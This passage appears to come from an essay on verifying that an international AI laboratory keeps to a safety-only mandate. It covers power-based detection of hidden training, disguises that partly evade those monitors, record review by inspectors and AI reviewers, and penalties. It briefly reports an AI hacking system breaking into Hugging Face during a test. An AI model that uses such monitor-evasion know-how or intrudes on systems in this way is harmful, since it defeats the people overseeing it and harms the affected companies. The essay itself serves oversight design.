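That is the size of training run above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training altogether.

### What the chip records reveal

Training an undeclared model of that size would require another 720,000 chip-hours. Taking them from other projects would leave those projects short, and using spare chips would raise the power consumption of machines that ought to be idle. A dishonest manager could alter the scheduler's records, so supervisors also need a measurement that the laboratory's staff don't control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes compute accounting, in which a verifier estimates how much work the chips did,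 for example from power meters, and checks that the declared projects explain nearly all of it. Inspectors would also have to count the chips and, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites, check the building for hidden rooms.

The estimate of compute needs to be fairly precise. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned system that should estimate compute from power readings to within 10 per cent. A laboratory with EFAI's reported 100 million chip-hours a year would use about 8.3 million a month. A thousand chips running for a month would use 720,000, which is less than 9 per cent of that, so supervisors could miss the run if their estimate for the whole site were 10 per cent too low. They would do better to meter each group of racks, where it would be obvious if a thousand chips were busy when they should be idle.

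Even perfect accounts of chip-hours would not show what the chips were used for. The team could spend its 720,000 chip-hours making models more persuasive instead of detecting their lies, and the totals would still match.

Small experiments are also very hard to detect. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026), a paper on automated searches for new AI methods, reports that a complete search for better ways to train language models took thousands of chip-hours, and that a search for reinforcement learning methods took hundreds. A 5,000-chip-hour search would use 0.7 per cent of the deception team's allowance, an amount the team might easily lose to crashed jobs. Yet that search could produce a training method that every developer wants.

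The problem may shrink if useful discoveries start to need more compute. Barnett calculated that, if past trends continued, the median improvement in 2028, excluding those that need almost no compute, would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100 chips to develop. That would use the team's whole allowance. But his figures come from research done mostly by people who had plenty of chips, and researchers hiding their work would have a strong reason to find experiments that need less compute.

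### Telling training from ordinary use

A power sensor outside the chip can help identify training even if the operator falsifies the software's reports. Running a model only passes data forward through it, while training also works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. The update draws power in a distinctive pattern.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of program. Their classifier told training, running a model and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it to the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training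 under three disguises but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that needs no examples of cheating. It uses recordings of one chip's supply current during permitted work and flags anything that looks different. The monitor found all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the recording of permitted work is contaminated, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure, so inspectors would have to supervise that recording closely.

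One false alarm every 8.8 hours is also too many for a large site, because 1,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 2,700 a day. Supervisors could choose to respond only when many chips raised alarms together, as they would in a large training run, but this would make small runs easier to miss.

A meter for the whole building would be much simpler to install. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a detector based on this rhythm identified at least 96 per cent of undisguised training. The best disguise evaded it in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still identified at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale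 tests, training a model equally well with that disguise took between 1.9 and 3.7 times as much compute. The results are encouraging, but the power data came from a simulation, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

All three studies suit a site whose operators have promised only to run models, but a research laboratory trains models every day. The deception team may fine-tune its models, and power readings won't show whether it is teaching them to lie or to write better software. The sensors would be more useful if the laboratory divided its machines. Most chips would only run finished models and would have alarms for training, while inspectors would examine every job in a smaller training hall. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also lists the option of restricting the connections between chips so that they can run models but can't easily train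 a large one together.

### Reading the experiments

Inspectors would have to examine the work to judge its purpose. The laboratory would keep the code, data, settings, starting model and results for every job. An inspector would expect the deception team's records to contain models that give deceptive answers and attempts to detect the deception. If the records showed a long series of experiments on making training cheaper, the inspector would ask the team to explain them.

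Because staff could falsify these records too, inspectors would pick short stretches of training at random and repeat them on chips under their own control, to check that the declared code and data produce roughly the declared result. Baker and colleagues warn that a clever operator might invent records that pass this test, so the test needs to be combined with further checks on the code and data. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot system for repeating work this way, which the firm is building on a rack of H200 chips.

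Supervisors would also want to know what data leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable to compute a hash of the data passing through, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the code. This would make it harder to send out the results of a secret run. The system is still only a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

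AI agents make this reading much harder. In Anthropic's experiment on ten faults in AI models, research agents carried out about 1,600 runs. A person reviewing 20 runs a day would need 80 working days to review them all. But the laboratory can store every instruction an agent receives and every command it issues, whereas two researchers who discuss an idea in person may leave no record. A laboratory where agents write most of the code could therefore have a more complete record than any human team, though the record is only useful for monitoring if someone can review it.

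Other AI models could do much of that reviewing. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes an AI inspector that would read confidential files, report only whether someone had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar idea but think it is unclear when AI agents will be reliable enough. A sensible start would be to have a model compare every run with the approved proposal and pass the odd ones to a person. The laboratory should use reviewers from more than one developer, since a model may miss the faults of agents built the same way. Inspectors could also plant known violations and count how many the reviewers miss. Kimpson tested his power monitor this way, which exposed one kind of failure but not another.

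A complete record is of little use if nobody examines it in time. Tech Policy Press reports that in 2026 a system using OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of the system's hacking ability. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. The deception team's models would be designed to misbehave, so the laboratory would need to review their actions as they happened.

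### Inspectors and colleagues

Resident inspectors would have offices in the laboratory and attend research meetings. Unlike WHO's smallpox inspectors, they could look at any work without notice. Inspectors who work among researchers for years may become too friendly with them, so the council should rotate the inspectors.

Governments would also have to decide whom the inspectors work for. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 compliance mechanisms in arms-control agreements. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms between two parties, the parties inspected each other. In agreements among more states, only 53 per cent of the mechanisms worked that way, and some used an international body. An AI laboratory could combine the two by employing its own permanent inspectors and letting any member send someone to accompany them.

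Inspectors can also learn a lot from staff. Baker and colleagues suggest regular interviews and confidential ways to report a violation. Confining the interviews to agreed questions would protect unrelated secrets. Employees would need to see some of what the laboratory had declared in order to recognise a false declaration. Regular meetings in person would make it harder for managers to keep a worried employee away from inspectors. The reporting programme could offer rewards and accept anonymous reports. The founding treaty should also protect employees from punishment by their own governments, which some may fear more than their managers.

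This method works best when a violation needs many people, as developing a large model can. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. An international staff would make collusion harder, because an American engineer has little reason to keep quiet about a secret Chinese project, and vice versa. But a small experiment may need only one researcher, and AI agents reduce the number of people who know about a large one. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training agents to report violations, although whoever controls the agents might remove that training.

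### The review before release

At the end of the month the deception team wants to publish a paper, a set of tests and the fine-tuned models. Reviewers can now measure whether the methods make models more capable, and search the logs for useful discoveries that the paper leaves out. They might approve the paper and tests but keep the deceptive models on the laboratory's own machines.

The reviewers need the power to block a model's release. Under a proposed American framework, a government body would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but couldn't block it, and developers could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that the requirement would bind developers only as far as the evaluators had the capacity to keep up. If reviewers at an international laboratory miss a deadline, the council should decide whether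 to release the model. The council could also set itself a deadline, so that reviewers couldn't suppress an inconvenient result by doing nothing.

A release review cannot stop researchers from using what they have learned elsewhere. A researcher who finds a better training method in a small experiment can leave it out of the paper, finish her contract and use it at a company. An employment contract could forbid this, but the laboratory would have trouble proving where the idea came from.

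### What is ready to use

Baker and colleagues give the fullest account of which methods work. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and described six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Flawed designs; insecure chips may need replacing |
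| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| External sensors | Meters estimate total work; verifiers repeat samples | Limited precision; unsolved technical problems |
| Protected reporting | Staff tell inspectors about violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | People may lie successfully |
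| National intelligence | States use spies and intercepted communications | Other members can't easily check the findings |

Governments could fairly soon use the three layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect that determined operators could get around the other three until research advances substantially. For example, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in the security features of its own chips and those of its competitor AMD.

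The analysis also covers only large-scale work, defined as thousands of chips running for several months. The deception project is smaller than that, so a secret run of the same size might fall within the margin of error of a monitoring system designed for the largest developers.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how long the remaining work will take. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could check AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. However, the Institute for Progress estimated in 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide worked on technical verification. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support such work. They warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress"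 (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Some developers are now starting to test monitoring methods on hardware. Lucid's testbed will run several methods on 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute for 18 months. The institute will choose how to attack the system without showing Lucid the plan, and the results will be public even if the system fails. Lucid says the testbed is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to extend it to a hundred thousand chips.

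### Why a shared laboratory is easier to check

Much of this technology is meant for a harder problem than a shared laboratory would face. If the United States and China limited their own AI development, each would want to check the other's data centres without revealing its own models or training methods. Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques that let one side run an agreed test on its private data and prove the result without revealing the data. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried an early version with Anthropic. Until such tools are secure, rivals may have to rely on clues such as power use.

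The members of a joint laboratory could agree to let inspectors see everything. An inspector who can read the code doesn't have to guess what a chip is doing from a power reading. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, make the general point that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. The founders would need to write this access into the treaty, because a director who wanted to hide something would be unlikely to grant it later.

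Each inspector with full access is another person who could steal a model. To reduce this risk, the laboratory could require inspectors to work on site in pairs and leave with only their written findings. Even with these precautions, a developer that lends the laboratory its newest model may refuse to let officials from rival states examine it. A laboratory that depends on such loans might have to keep some inspectors out of certain areas.

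The members' consent also covers only the laboratory, not their national institutes. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing centres as a separate task. For a joint laboratory, that task would remain with intelligence agencies or be covered by a wider treaty.

### Penalties

When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses, starting with a request for clarification and moving to closer inspection, a temporary pause in computing and partial penalties. A laboratory could adapt these responses.

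| What inspectors find | Response |
|---|---|
| A small overrun or missing records | The team explains and repairs the record |
| A large amount of unexplained computing | Inspectors pause the jobs and investigate |
| Experiments outside the approved plan | The project loses its remaining compute; reviewers hold back the results |
| Deliberate concealment | The laboratory dismisses those responsible |
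| Involvement by managers or a member government | The council suspends funding, access or voting rights |

Withdrawing compute is the most practical penalty, because an operator can stop a job in minutes without asking a court or a government. It would hurt a research team immediately, and the laboratory could restore access to the chips if the suspicion proved wrong. But whoever can stop jobs could abuse this power to obstruct a rival's research. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. A compromise would let inspectors pause a job for two days on their own authority and require a council vote for a longer pause.

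Suspending the laboratory's funding is a much cruder penalty, since it would also stop the honest projects, and a member that wanted the laboratory to fail might welcome it. The council should therefore reserve it for cases in which management took part in the violation. It would also help if members paid a year in advance into an account that the council controlled. Otherwise a government could threaten to withhold its contribution to protect its own scientists from punishment.

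The rules should also reward people for reporting mistakes. A team leader who reports an overrun the same day probably made an honest mistake, and deserves more trust than one who waits for inspectors to find it. No penalty can recover a method that researchers have already taken elsewhere, so the laboratory has to rely on the expectation of getting caught to deter them.

### A trial with planted violations

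The Institute for Progress has proposed a competition that could show how realistic that expectation is. Teams would receive small computing clusters, sign mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one.

A trial for a research mandate could use the same idea inside one working laboratory with about 1,000 chips. For six months its scientists would do real, approved projects, but the organisers would secretly ask some of them to break the rules in harmless ways. Some of these scientists would start large undeclared training runs, some would use an approved allowance for a different purpose, and others would use small experiments to look for a general training improvement. One group of inspectors would see only power readings and chip records. Another would also have the code, the logs, AI reviewers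 and interviews with staff. Neither group would know how many violations to expect.

The organisers would record how many violations each group found, how long it took, and how often it accused an innocent team. They would need a fair number of cases, because even if inspectors caught all 30 planted violations of one kind, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

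If both groups caught nearly all the large runs, governments could rely on a limit on the scale of training. To enforce a safety-only mandate, inspectors would also have to notice when approved compute was used for the wrong purpose and when small experiments produced valuable methods. If the inspectors with full access still missed most of those cases, governments could not count on monitoring to enforce the mandate. The members would then have to decide whether they trusted the researchers enough to fund the laboratory anyway.
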